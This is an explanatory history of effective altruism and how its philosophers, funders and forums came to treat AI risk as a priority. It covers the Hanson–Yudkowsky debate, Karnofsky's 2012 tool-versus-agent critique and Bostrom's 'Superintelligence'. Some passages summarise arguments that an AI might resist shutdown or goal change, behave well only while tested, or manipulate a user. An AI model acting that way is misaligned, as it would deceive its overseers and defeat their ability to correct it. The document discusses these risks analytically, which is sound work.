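# Effective altruism's research groups, funders, writers and podcasts, and how they shaped AI safety

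## What effective altruism is and who belongs to its network

Effective altruism (EA) is a set of ideas and a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with money or time. It began among philosophers at Oxford and took its present form around 2011. Its supporters have paid for malaria nets and campaigned against battery cages. Many of them also came to believe artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and over some twenty years the movement's grantmakers, research groups, forums and podcasts became a main source of money, staff and arguments for the people trying to prevent one. That work has made EA a political issue. Many in the Trump administration think the movement feeds unfounded and exaggerated fears about AI, according to an explainer by the news agency AFP, published in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard in October 2026.

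MacAskill and Pummer, two philosophers sympathetic to the movement, one of them a founder, define it in *Effective Altruism* (2020) as the project of trying to find out, by evidence and reason, how to do the most good, and then trying to do it without breaking moral constraints such as those against lying or stealing. "Good" means well-being, at least provisionally, and everyone's well-being counts equally. The definition doesn't specify how much anyone should give, so MacAskill and Pummer call it a category mistake to equate effective altruism with utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right only if no alternative would produce more well-being.

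Critics have not accepted the separation. *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, presents EA as an application of consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge acts by their results. Even a friendly post on the movement's own forum, *clarifying the core of effective altruism*, calls it odd to leave moral claims out of the definition when the people who take part are distinguished by a shared belief that morality is important. The disagreement arises partly because one side is describing what the definition allows and the other is describing who takes part. A Kantian could take up the project as MacAskill and Pummer define it, for some part of her life, without contradiction, but this doesn't mean that many Kantians have done so.

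Richard Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami and a proponent of EA, told AFP that the movement has three big causes: global poverty, factory-farmed animals, and global catastrophic risks such as a severe pandemic, a nuclear war or a loss of control over AI. He called the third cause "the most controversial one".

Effective altruists usually begin the case for a cause by comparing what money achieves or where it goes. *Effective altruism in depth*, the introduction on the movement's main website, cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that insecticide-treated bednets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, while rich governments will typically spend over $1 million to save one of their own citizens. (GiveWell's estimate changes over time; in 2020 MacAskill and Pummer gave it as about $3,500.) Nearly 10 billion land animals live and die in American factory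 farms each year. Advocacy against factory farming gets $97 million a year in the United States, compared with about $5 billion for pet shelters. The same introduction compares the few thousand researchers who work on keeping advanced AI systems under human direction with the hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, who work on making AI more powerful.

### How effective altruists compare problems

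Most charities pick a problem first and then look for good ways to tackle it. Effective altruists try to choose the problem too. They call this cause prioritisation: comparing whole problems, such as malaria and AI risk, to decide where extra resources do most good. Their best-known tool for it has three factors, scale (or importance), tractability (or solvability) and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, published by a charity that gives career advice, turns them into three ratios:

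good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The inner terms cancel, which leaves good done per extra dollar. Splitting the quantity into three factors is useful because a person who cannot estimate it directly may still be able to estimate each factor.

In this invented example, a disease causes the loss of a million years of healthy life each year, and governments and charities spend $10 million a year fighting it. Solving 1% of the problem would save 10,000 healthy years. Doubling the spending would solve 10% of the problem, and each 1% increase would solve 0.1%. An extra $100,000 is a 1% increase, so it would save 1,000 healthy years, at $100 each. The second column of figures shows the same disease after spending has risen tenfold.

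| | $10 million a year | $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years per 1% of the problem solved | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share solved per 1% more resources | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Increase in resources per extra dollar | 0.00001% | 0.000001% |
| Healthy years per extra dollar | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Cost of one healthy year | $100 | $1,000 |

80,000 Hours converts these numbers to logarithmic scores, which are added instead of multiplied, and two points represent a factor of ten. The invented disease scores 8 for scale, 6 for solvability and 8 for neglectedness, for a total of 22. After the tenfold rise in spending, the neglectedness score drops to 6 and the total to 20.

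The table holds the second row fixed while spending grows, and that is an empirical assumption. It rests on what Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, called the law of logarithmic returns: in an area made up of many disparate problems, benefits tend to grow with the logarithm of the resources invested, over a reasonable range. If the benefit is k log R plus a constant, where R is total spending, then one more dollar adds about k/R. Ten times the spending gives a tenth of the return. The usual explanation is that people take the best opportunities first. (Strictly, on a logarithmic curve where each doubling solves 10%, the first one per cent of new money solves about 0.14%, a little more than the table allows. The tenfold gap between the columns stays.)

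Returns do not diminish on every problem. If the problem is a heap of rubbish, each lorry takes away the same amount however many went before. In a new pandemic, doubling vaccine spending from $1 million would achieve next to nothing, whereas doubling it from $100 billion might achieve a great deal. And where nobody has spent anything, the percentage increase in spending is undefined. EA Forum Wiki's *ITN framework* describes one fix, from 2022, in which MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder replaced neglectedness with "leverage", a factor that allows for constant or rising returns. So "it isn't neglected" is a weak objection to working on a problem unless there is also reason to think that returns diminish there.

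80,000 Hours acknowledges that a narrow problem such as malaria will look better than a broad one such as global health, because someone has already picked out the promising part. Its staff treat a gap of three points or fewer as a close call. The scores imply that some problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others, but the staff do not believe the differences are that large.

The ranges of the scoring tables are less visible but affect the ranking more. 80,000 Hours scores scale from 0 to 16 but solvability only from 0 to 8, so a problem with enormous stakes can stay near the top even if hardly anyone knows how to solve it. To compare different kinds of stakes, it treats a 0.01% reduction in the risk of human extinction as equal to saving 10 million years of healthy life each year. It calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain and sensitive to value judgements. Someone who rejects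 this equivalence can use the same formula and rank malaria first.

### Existential risk, longtermism and the AI terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. Global catastrophic risk is a broader category that also includes, for example, a war that kills a billion people but leaves survivors able to recover. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism is the view that it is the overriding one.

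MacAskill and Pummer set out the arithmetic behind longtermism. The Earth alone could host around 10 million billion people over the next billion years. If all of those lives count, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a trillion is worth 10,000 lives in expectation, more than a project that will almost certainly save a thousand people today. They raise this as an objection to EA, because many people think that a method with such results has gone wrong. They reply that EA does not presuppose how to weigh tiny probabilities or possible future people, and that working this out is part of the project. This is a fair reply about EA's definition, but it helps less with the movement's spending, since a grantmaker has to act on some answer, and 80,000 Hours says it takes a longtermist view when it assesses scale.

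AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially very capable ones. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of capability. That level is often transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Timelines matter to donors because funding a ten-year doctoral programme is a poor use of money if the forecast is five years.

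### The bodies in the network and what passes between them

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former journalist, provide most of its money. GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators assess charities, and 80,000 Hours advises people on careers. The research groups have included the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, both at Oxford and both now closed, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Members argue on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site that began separately, and newsletters and podcasts spread the arguments. The Centre for Effective Altruism is one of the network's central organizations. It runs conferences, supports hundreds of student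 and city groups, moderates the EA Forum and makes grants through EA Funds.

Money, people and ideas move between these groups, and the three-factor method is an example of an idea that spread this way. According to the EA Forum Wiki, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the unit that became Open Philanthropy. Cotton-Barratt produced the formal version in late 2014. 80,000 Hours then built it into its career advice, within about three years of Karnofsky's original work. Users of the EA Forum have published criticisms of the method ever since.

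People move through the network in a similar way, from a student group to a conference, then to a careers adviser and a grant-funded job. Funders use the term "field-building" for spending on training, fellowships and conferences to enlarge a research field. MacAskill and Pummer observe that many effective altruists base their donations very closely on the recommendations of evaluators such as GiveWell. This spares thousands of donors from repeating the same research, but it also means that a few people's mistakes can affect many donations.

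### Effective altruists and rationalists

LessWrong belongs mainly to the rationalist community, which formed online around the blogs Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex. The community's best-known figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Rationalists start by asking how to hold true beliefs and act well on them, given what psychologists know about bias and what probability theory requires, while effective altruists start by asking how to help others. A person can care a great deal about reasoning well without giving to charity, or give a tenth of her salary to buy bednets without having heard of Yudkowsky.

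Rationalists and effective altruists nonetheless share many members, and The Standard says both groups believe that preventing human extinction should be a top priority. That is roughly right for rationalists, but the belief fits one of effective altruism's three big causes, and donors who fund malaria nets and cage-free campaigns need not share it.

### Why membership is in dispute

EA has no membership list to settle who belongs. MacAskill and Pummer treat being an effective altruist as a matter of degree, like being a fast runner, and do not require any contact with the movement. By their definition, some people qualified millennia before it existed. *Effective altruism in depth* similarly counts anyone who applies the movement's principles in trying to help others. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *What is effective altruism?* defines the community a little more narrowly, as people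 who make helping others a significant part of their lives and use evidence and reason to work out how. Outside observers, such as journalists or senators, cannot check whether someone meets any of these definitions, so in practice they use three tests.

The simplest way to identify effective altruists is to count the people who call themselves that. This respects people's own account of their beliefs, but it misses anyone with a reason to avoid the label, and such reasons have multiplied. Pirate Wires' *misanthropic altruism* (2026), a hostile essay, claims that many effective altruists renounced the name after a run of scandals, especially the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and EA donor now serving 25 years for fraud. People who decline the label may be protecting their reputation, may share little with the movement beyond its concern about AI, or may have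 changed their minds, and an outsider can't tell which from the refusal alone.

Funding is better documented, since anyone can look up a published grant. A grant is good evidence of what the funder wanted, but much weaker evidence of what the recipient believes. Open Philanthropy became the largest funder of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in 2016 and was an early investor in the meat-substitute maker Impossible Foods. Defining the movement by funding alone would include both organizations, along with their public-health researchers and food scientists.

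Staff and personal ties identify people whom the other tests miss. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says he is not part of EA, yet Karnofsky was once his roommate and is married to his sister. Such ties show who hears whose arguments and can raise a fair question about conflicts of interest, but they don't show that people agree. The AI safety field is also small, and many of its researchers have worked together, so an investigator could connect nearly anyone in it to EA in two or three steps.

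Supporters and opponents of effective altruism both change where they draw its boundary to suit the occasion. *Effective altruism in depth* lists the alignment teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among its examples of what EA has done in practice, and critics draw a similarly broad boundary when they want to assign blame. The phrase "EA-linked" is therefore informative only when the writer specifies whether the link is self-description, funding or staff. A grant can establish that EA money paid for a piece of research, but showing that the researcher shared the donor's goals requires separate evidence.

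## 2000 to 2011: futurists, bloggers and charity evaluators

The name "effective altruism" came into use at the end of 2011. In the decade before, the people who later shared it worked on two different problems. One group, mostly futurists and philosophers, worried that new technology could end human history. The other compared charities to find out which did the most for poor people. The two groups met largely in Oxford and on a few blogs.

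### Two institutes for the far future

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. ("Singularity" was the futurists' word for the point at which machines outthink people and the future becomes impossible to foresee.) He first meant to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, but then began to worry that a superintelligent machine might be dangerous. From 2005 the institute's staff, now in Silicon Valley, worked on that danger, which AI scientists largely ignored. In 2006 they started a conference, the Singularity Summit, at first with Stanford University and with funding from the investor Peter Thiel. The institute was small, and in 2011 its offices were four apartments in Berkeley.

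Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, ran the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. In the 1990s he had joined the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to improve human bodies and lengthen human lives. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough's article in the magazine Asterisk, describes how the institute began. (Coefficient Giving helps to fund Asterisk.) James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, gave Oxford over £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history, and a small part of it paid for FHI. According to institute lore, Martin and Bostrom had sat next to each other at a donors' dinner. Anders Sandberg, another Extropian, started working at FHI in January 2006.

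*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is an insider's account of what followed. Martin's school at Oxford supplied £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, and in the early years Bostrom had only three salaried researchers. They covered other costs by studying topics that academic funders would support, including a European Union project on the ethics of enhancing human cognition. FHI members had discussed AI for years as one of many dangers, but it became a core part of their academic research only after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest.

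### The argument of "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom published the institute's most influential argument, "Astronomical Waste" (2003), in the journal *Utilitas* two years before the institute opened. The short paper begins with the losses from delay, since burning stars are wasting energy that could support people. Bostrom estimates how many lives are lost for each second of delay in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He makes one estimate for people who exist as computer simulations and another for people with biological bodies.

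| | Simulated people | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People each star could support | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People alive at one time | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Potential lives lost per second of delay | about 10²⁹ | about 10¹⁴ |

The 10²⁵ is the 10⁴² operations a second that Bostrom thinks a star could power, divided by the 10¹⁷ he allows for a human brain. The last row assumes that a life lasts about a century, or roughly three billion seconds.

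Bostrom goes on to argue that safety matters far more than speed, but Ough's summary of the paper stops before this point, which leaves the impression that humanity should hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now might speed up or delay the settlement of space by years or decades. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1% of it, and so, in expectation, does a rise of one percentage point in the chance of early extinction. So Bostrom says that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

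The conclusion depends on the moral premise that creating a happy life, whenever it is lived, is as large a gain as an equally happy life today. Derek Parfit, another Oxford philosopher, had argued along similar lines in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He claimed that the difference between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everybody is much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%.

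Many people reject the premise. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and a person who never exists has lost nothing. Bostrom answers that someone with this view should still fear extinction, because it would kill everyone now alive and deprive them of the very long lives that technology might one day offer. But existing people are dying while they wait, so she would also care a good deal about speed and would not accept the exchange rate of ten million years.

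Readers have disagreed about which ethical theories the argument applies to. Peter (2007), in *Astronomical Waste*, a blog post named after the paper, thought it applied to nearly any reasonable ethics that is neither selfish nor narrow, and concluded that philanthropy should go mainly to preventing extinction. Sandberg ties it to utilitarianism and other theories that add up welfare. Sandberg's reading is closer to the paper. Peter, a self-described stock market speculator, was treating the paper as advice to donors four years before effective altruism had its name.

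The empirical premises matter less than one might expect. If the chance that people can ever settle other stars is only one in a million, the expected loss falls from 10³⁸ lives a century to 10³², which is still far more than any charity could save. A more serious problem is that nobody knows how to lower the risk of extinction by a given amount. Bostrom put a value on reducing it by one percentage point but didn't show how to do so.

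### Why a powerful AI might not be benevolent

Yudkowsky began writing on Overcoming Bias in November 2006. It was a group blog about rationality and the future that FHI helped to start. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and an FHI research associate, was its other main writer. In 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the core of LessWrong.

He set out his case about AI most fully in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. He argued that people expect a clever machine to have roughly human motives because every clever thing they have met was human. But human kindness came from a particular evolutionary history that a machine would not share. An AI would pursue whatever goal its design gave it, and more matter and energy help with almost any goal. It could harm people without hating them, since they are "made out of atoms which it can use for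 something else".

Yudkowsky used an example to explain how engineers could fail even if they tried to build a kind AI rather than choosing a mind at random. Suppose programmers want an AI to value human happiness and train it on pictures of smiling people. Smiles and happiness go together in training, so the programmers cannot tell which of the two the AI has learned to value. If it learned to value smiles, it might fill space with microscopic smiling faces once it became powerful enough. The example does not show that most well-meant designs would fail. Engineers also usually correct their mistakes after a first failure, so Yudkowsky needed to show why they might not be able to do so with AI.

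He answered that AI could advance very quickly. An AI that could improve its own design would become better at improving it, which he compared to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9994 further improvements, the process dies out after about 1,700 improvements. If the average is 1.0006, the process keeps growing until it runs short of some outside resource. A tiny increase in the AI's ability could therefore turn slow progress into explosive growth, and its builders might not see the threshold coming.

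### The 2008 debate with Robin Hanson

Hanson doubted that any one machine would pull so far ahead. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and the Singularity Institute, by then called MIRI, published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In the book, "foom" means an AI very rapidly improving its own abilities.

Hanson opened with an invented company, UberTool, whose staff plan to build tools that help them build better tools, and to keep the results to themselves until they can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could be tools of this kind. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If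 any team was going to pull away from the rest of the world, it should have been this one, but by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed.

Hanson concluded that most tools need a few key insights and thousands of small ones, which a large community of builders and users accumulates. He expected the next great innovation to spread beyond its inventors because information leaks. Farming and industry had spread this way, although the first form of life seems to have wiped out every rival.

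Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was incomplete, because inventing a better mouse did not improve Engelbart's brain. He wrote that the important factor was how quickly a competitor's output turns back into its own resources or structure. An AI that rewrote its own code would be improving the system that makes the improvements. Yudkowsky thought this also explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

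Yudkowsky expected that one project's AI could go from modest ability to control of the world in weeks or even hours, and that the future would then depend entirely on its goals. Hanson expected growth to speed up across the whole economy, with many firms trading and copying from one another. He also thought software copies of human brains would probably arrive before AI that programmers had designed from scratch. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would jump from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10%. That gap is smaller than the tone of the debate suggests. By Bostrom's arithmetic, even a fraction of 1% would justify a lot of work, and Hanson agreed that some people should be thinking about how to make such machines friendly.

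A writer on the economics site Econlib agreed with Hanson about gradual change but was surprised that he took superintelligence seriously, arguing that observation is a better guide to the world than imagination. That is a sound general rule, but it is less helpful here because by the time anyone can observe a superintelligence, it will be too late to prepare for one.

Events so far haven't fully matched either forecast. AI has arrived before anyone has copied a human brain into software. Several companies, rather than a lone project, build the leading systems, which is closer to what Hanson expected. Yudkowsky has since written that deep learning, the method behind these systems, scaled and generalised faster and earlier than the view he defended in 2008 had implied. But his central claim was about machines well beyond human ability, and the evidence so far can't settle it.

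### Singer's argument and the charity evaluators

The charity evaluators drew on an older argument. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), the Australian philosopher Peter Singer started from the premise that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. He then argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in and save the child, even if their clothes get muddy. Singer saw no reason why this duty should depend on how far away the person in need is or whether other people could also help. He concluded that people in rich countries do wrong when they spend money on things they do not need instead of giving it to famine relief.

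Critics have mostly said that this is too demanding. Singer also offered a weaker principle, which requires people to help only when they would give up nothing morally significant, but even following that would change how most well-off people live. The argument is also hard to apply in practice, because a donor usually knows neither what a charity does with the money nor whether it helps, whereas the passer-by can see the child and knows that wading in will work.

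Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, two young hedge-fund analysts, wanted to give away some of their own money, but charities could not tell them what a donation achieved. They left their jobs and in 2007 founded GiveWell, which publishes its reasoning so that donors can check it.

In Oxford, Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, decided in 2009 to commit a large part of his income to effective charities. Giving What We Can's *Our History* credits Singer, among others, with inspiring the decision. Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can that November, and its members now pledge a tenth of their earnings. Within a year, 64 people had joined and pledged $21 million, about $330,000 each, mostly in money they had yet to earn.

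Ord also studied where the money should go, and showed that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by many orders of magnitude. Sandberg, his colleague at FHI, warns that a funder who fails to compare programmes could easily lose 99% of the good the money might have done.

MacAskill and Benjamin Todd extended the reasoning from donating money to choosing a career. According to *History of effective altruism*, they soft-launched High Impact Careers in February 2011. The project was soon renamed 80,000 Hours, after the approximate number of hours in a working life. One of its early suggestions was "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary.

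### Where the two groups met

Readers of LessWrong and members of Giving What We Can both thought that numbers should guide altruism, even when people's feelings don't change with the numbers. In 2007 Yudkowsky wrote about an experiment in which researchers asked people what they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. He called this scope insensitivity, and Ord wanted donors to stop making the same mistake.

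They did not need to agree about the future. Singer applied his principle to people who were already suffering. To move from Singer's view to Bostrom's, a donor would also have to accept that adding happy people to the world does good.

Ord accepted both arguments, and he is the clearest case of a person active in both groups. While he was building up Giving What We Can he also worked with FHI's researchers. In 2010 he, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg published a paper on very small risks, such as the chance that a particle accelerator might destroy the planet. Their main point was that a safety argument can itself be wrong:

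P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

As an invented example, suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious error, and the risk in those cases is one in 10,000. The possibility of error then contributes a risk of one in ten million, which is about a hundred times the physicists' figure and nearly all of the total. Ord and his colleagues used this argument to criticise reassuring estimates. The same caution applies to alarming ones, including any that multiply a tiny probability by 10³⁸ lives.

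Oxford philosophers also lived and worked close together. Ough reports that Bostrom and Sandberg lodged in Parfit's house. In its first years FHI shared offices with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics in Littlegate House, in the middle of the city. It is less clear whether FHI's better-known office share with the Centre for Effective Altruism began before 2012. FHI's profile on the jobs site Idealist describes the shared office, but it also mentions a joint project that the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our history* dates to 2014, so it may describe a later period. Giving What We Can also had no full-time staff in need of desks until the summer of 2012.

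Donors shared by the futurists and the charity evaluators are even harder to find. Thiel's money went to the Singularity Summit. In the winter of 2010, Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, and another donor offered to match $125,000 in gifts to the Singularity Institute. Tallinn also visited FHI, but its private donors gave only £760,000 in total before 2016, by Sandberg's count, and most of its money came from Martin's school. Donors such as Thiel and Tallinn connected the futurists with one another, while the charity evaluators relied in these years on former colleagues' donations and volunteers' time.

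The name "effective altruism" came from the charity side. MacAskill recalls in *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’* that he wrote to his colleagues in October 2011 asking for a word for someone who tries to live a high-impact life, because he hated the current term, "do-gooder". Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours also needed a name for the charity they were about to register together. Seventeen people, including Ord, MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, voted and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism". MacAskill writes in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* that this vote, on 3 December 2011, coined the term, though an online article had used it as a title in 2003.

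At first the name "effective altruism" did not clearly include the futurists. The March 2012 blog post *A Name for a Movement?* lists GiveWell, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and three other projects as parts of the movement. None of the six worked on AI. Two months later Karnofsky published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong. But by 2014 Ord, MacAskill and Beckstead were writing a report with Bostrom on the dangers of new technology.

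## 2012 to 2016: AI risk becomes a priority

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell advised donors against funding the Singularity Institute. In 2016 he made the dangers of advanced AI a major priority at Open Philanthropy. He published long explanations of both decisions, so readers can compare his reasons, although the later explanation relies on his memory of why he changed his mind.

In June 2010, Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog (GiveWell 2010) that AI brought "enormous risks and upsides", but that he did not see the Singularity Institute as a strong opportunity for donors. He never thought the subject was silly, but for years he considered himself unqualified to judge the institute's arguments. He gave more weight to the fact that hardly any computer scientists endorsed them, and guessed that the experts knew of a good counterargument and weren't bothering to state it.

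### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky (2012) posted *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* on LessWrong on 11 May. He began by restating the institute's case, which was that someone may build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 20 to 100 years. He took AGI to mean a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. According to the institute's case, the AGI will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes. It will reshape the world to get the highest score, and nobody will be able to stop it. Its designers therefore need a theory of how to make the function "Friendly", or reasonably in harmony with what humans want.

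Karnofsky doubted that such a theory would help much. Even if the institute built an AGI with a formal proof of its Friendliness, and 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked the proof, he put the chance of catastrophe at over 90%. The programmers might have written down their values wrongly, written them down correctly without foreseeing the consequences, or given the machine a faulty model of the world. He argued that complex plans usually fail unless people can test and correct them, and nobody could test this one first.

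He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design. Google Maps compares routes, scores them and shows the user the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky called this kind of software a tool. An agent, in his terms, also carries out the best-scoring action. Both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the data, so a programmer who can separate the calculation from the action can have the machine just display its answer. A tool has no goal of its own, so it has no reason to deceive anyone, and people could use a very capable one to work out how to build a safe agent. Karnofsky argued that by assuming AGI would be an agent, the institute was encouraging the more dangerous approach.

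Karnofsky's remaining objection was that the institute's scenario required many separate things to be true. If an argument has five independent steps and each is 70% likely, the conclusion is about 17% likely. He particularly doubted that AI would jump suddenly from narrow skills to general ones. He thought specialised programs might change the world so much beforehand that any theory of Friendliness would be obsolete. In an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, which GiveWell (2011) published, he had compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet. He thought there was an over 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

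Karnofsky then argued that the organisation had few impressive endorsements or achievements, that its staff seemed to believe without good evidence that they were unusually rational, and that they spent much of their time on things other than AI research. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of that year's budget.

Supporters often told him that the stakes were high enough to justify a donation even if the institute had only a tiny chance of success. Karnofsky called this a form of Pascal's Mugging, Yudkowsky's name for a puzzle in which a mugger promises an astronomical reward in return for a small payment. Anyone who simply multiplies the reward by the chance that the mugger is honest will pay up if the promise is large enough. In a 2011 blog post Karnofsky had used Bayesian statistics to explain why donors shouldn't reason this way. They should treat a calculation of a donation's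 value as a rough measurement and combine it with what they know about donations in general. In the simplest case, where both follow a bell curve and the average donation has a value of zero:

adjusted value = calculated value × s² ÷ (s² + e²)

Here s is the spread of true values among donations and e is the typical error in the calculation. If s is 1, a calculated value of 2 with an error of 2 shrinks to 0.4, and one of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 shrinks to 0.001. A larger estimate is therefore less persuasive if the uncertainty grows with it. This result depends on the bell curve, which makes extreme successes almost impossible. Ord's comparisons of health programmes suggested that extreme differences do exist, and in those cases a large estimate deserves more weight.

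### The replies from Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) answered only Karnofsky's point about tools. Karnofsky had pictured a machine that considers every possible action, predicts the result of each and reports the best. Yudkowsky replied that no program can check every action, so it must take shortcuts, and the shortcuts affect which plans it finds. The machine would also have to work out what its user wants, predict events in the real world and explain its plan, and Karnofsky had not said how it would do any of this. Even a chess computer's full reason for a move is a search tree of billions of positions, which no person can read.

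Programmers might therefore instruct the machine to prefer plans that people can understand. But then it would choose its words partly for their effect on people. A LessWrong reader gave the example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself. The machine would score this plan as a perfect success because the disease is gone at no cost.

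Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software normally works as a tool. Cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs buy shares without anyone approving each action. He argued that users notice the programs that make suggestions more than the many that act on their own.

These are good reasons to doubt that a tool would be safe. They are weaker objections to Karnofsky's comparison, because he had claimed only that tools were safer than agents, and Yudkowsky allowed that a tool might turn out to be the best design. Yudkowsky's main conclusion was that both designs need specialists who can see how the mathematics might go wrong.

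Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, conceded more. After reading a draft, he had told Karnofsky that some of the complaints were correct, especially about the organisation's past competence, and that the institute had not yet answered the others clearly in writing. He agreed that Friendly AI was extremely hard to build, but said this mattered only if there was a safer alternative. He argued that tools did not provide one, because agents are powerful and somebody will want that power. Even if six careful teams built tools, a seventh might build an agent. Karnofsky had anticipated this argument. He thought a team that reckless would also ignore a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy was security to stop people from launching dangerous machines.

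Muehlhauser answered the objection about the long chain of steps by arguing that the case for specialists needed only for machines to eventually perform most tasks, not for AI's abilities to jump suddenly. This claim was more modest than the one Yudkowsky had defended against Hanson in 2008, and closer to the one Karnofsky later accepted.

### Beckstead's thesis and Bostrom's "Superintelligence"

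Nick Beckstead, who had voted on the name "Centre for Effective Altruism", made the movement's fullest philosophical case for caring about the distant future. In his Rutgers University doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), he argued that humanity might survive for millions, billions or even trillions of years. If so, he reasoned, the future's expected value is astronomically large, and what matters most is how our actions affect the general course our descendants follow.

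Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" had focused on avoiding extinction. Beckstead added that a small change could matter as much if it lasted. If the whole future has value V, making all of it 1% better is worth 0.01V, the same as cutting the chance of early extinction by one percentage point. Both arguments depend on counting good lives equally whenever people live them, but Beckstead's also depends on actions today having predictable effects that do not fade. Most actions meet that condition less easily than preventing extinction does, because extinction is permanent.

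Beckstead's reasoning led him to suggest that saving a life in a rich country might be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries have more innovation and more productive workers. Critics have quoted the passage ever since. His argument concerned long-run effects, not whose welfare counts for more, but it reversed the advice that had brought many donors to GiveWell.

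Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the corresponding argument about AI. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and argued in four steps that building one could end in disaster:

1. A machine near human level might improve quickly, and the leading project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to dominate the world.
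2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips.
3. Most final goals give a machine similar reasons to stay switched on, to keep its goals unchanged and to acquire resources.
4. A machine with bad goals has reason to behave well while it is weak and people are testing it, so good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of what it will do later.

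Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks from artificial intelligence* points out that the danger does not require the machine to be conscious. Hanson had disputed the first step in 2008. The second step shows only that bad goals are possible. Bostrom argued that they are likely because human values are hard to specify, a difficulty Yudkowsky had illustrated with smiling faces. Bostrom also discussed Karnofsky's tools, and warned that a powerful enough search for solutions might find plans with unintended effects.

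### Open Philanthropy and the Puerto Rico conference

Open Philanthropy began as GiveWell Labs, a project GiveWell announced in September 2011 to look at causes outside its usual "proven, cost-effective, scalable" charities. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, became its partner. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014 and separated from GiveWell in 2017.

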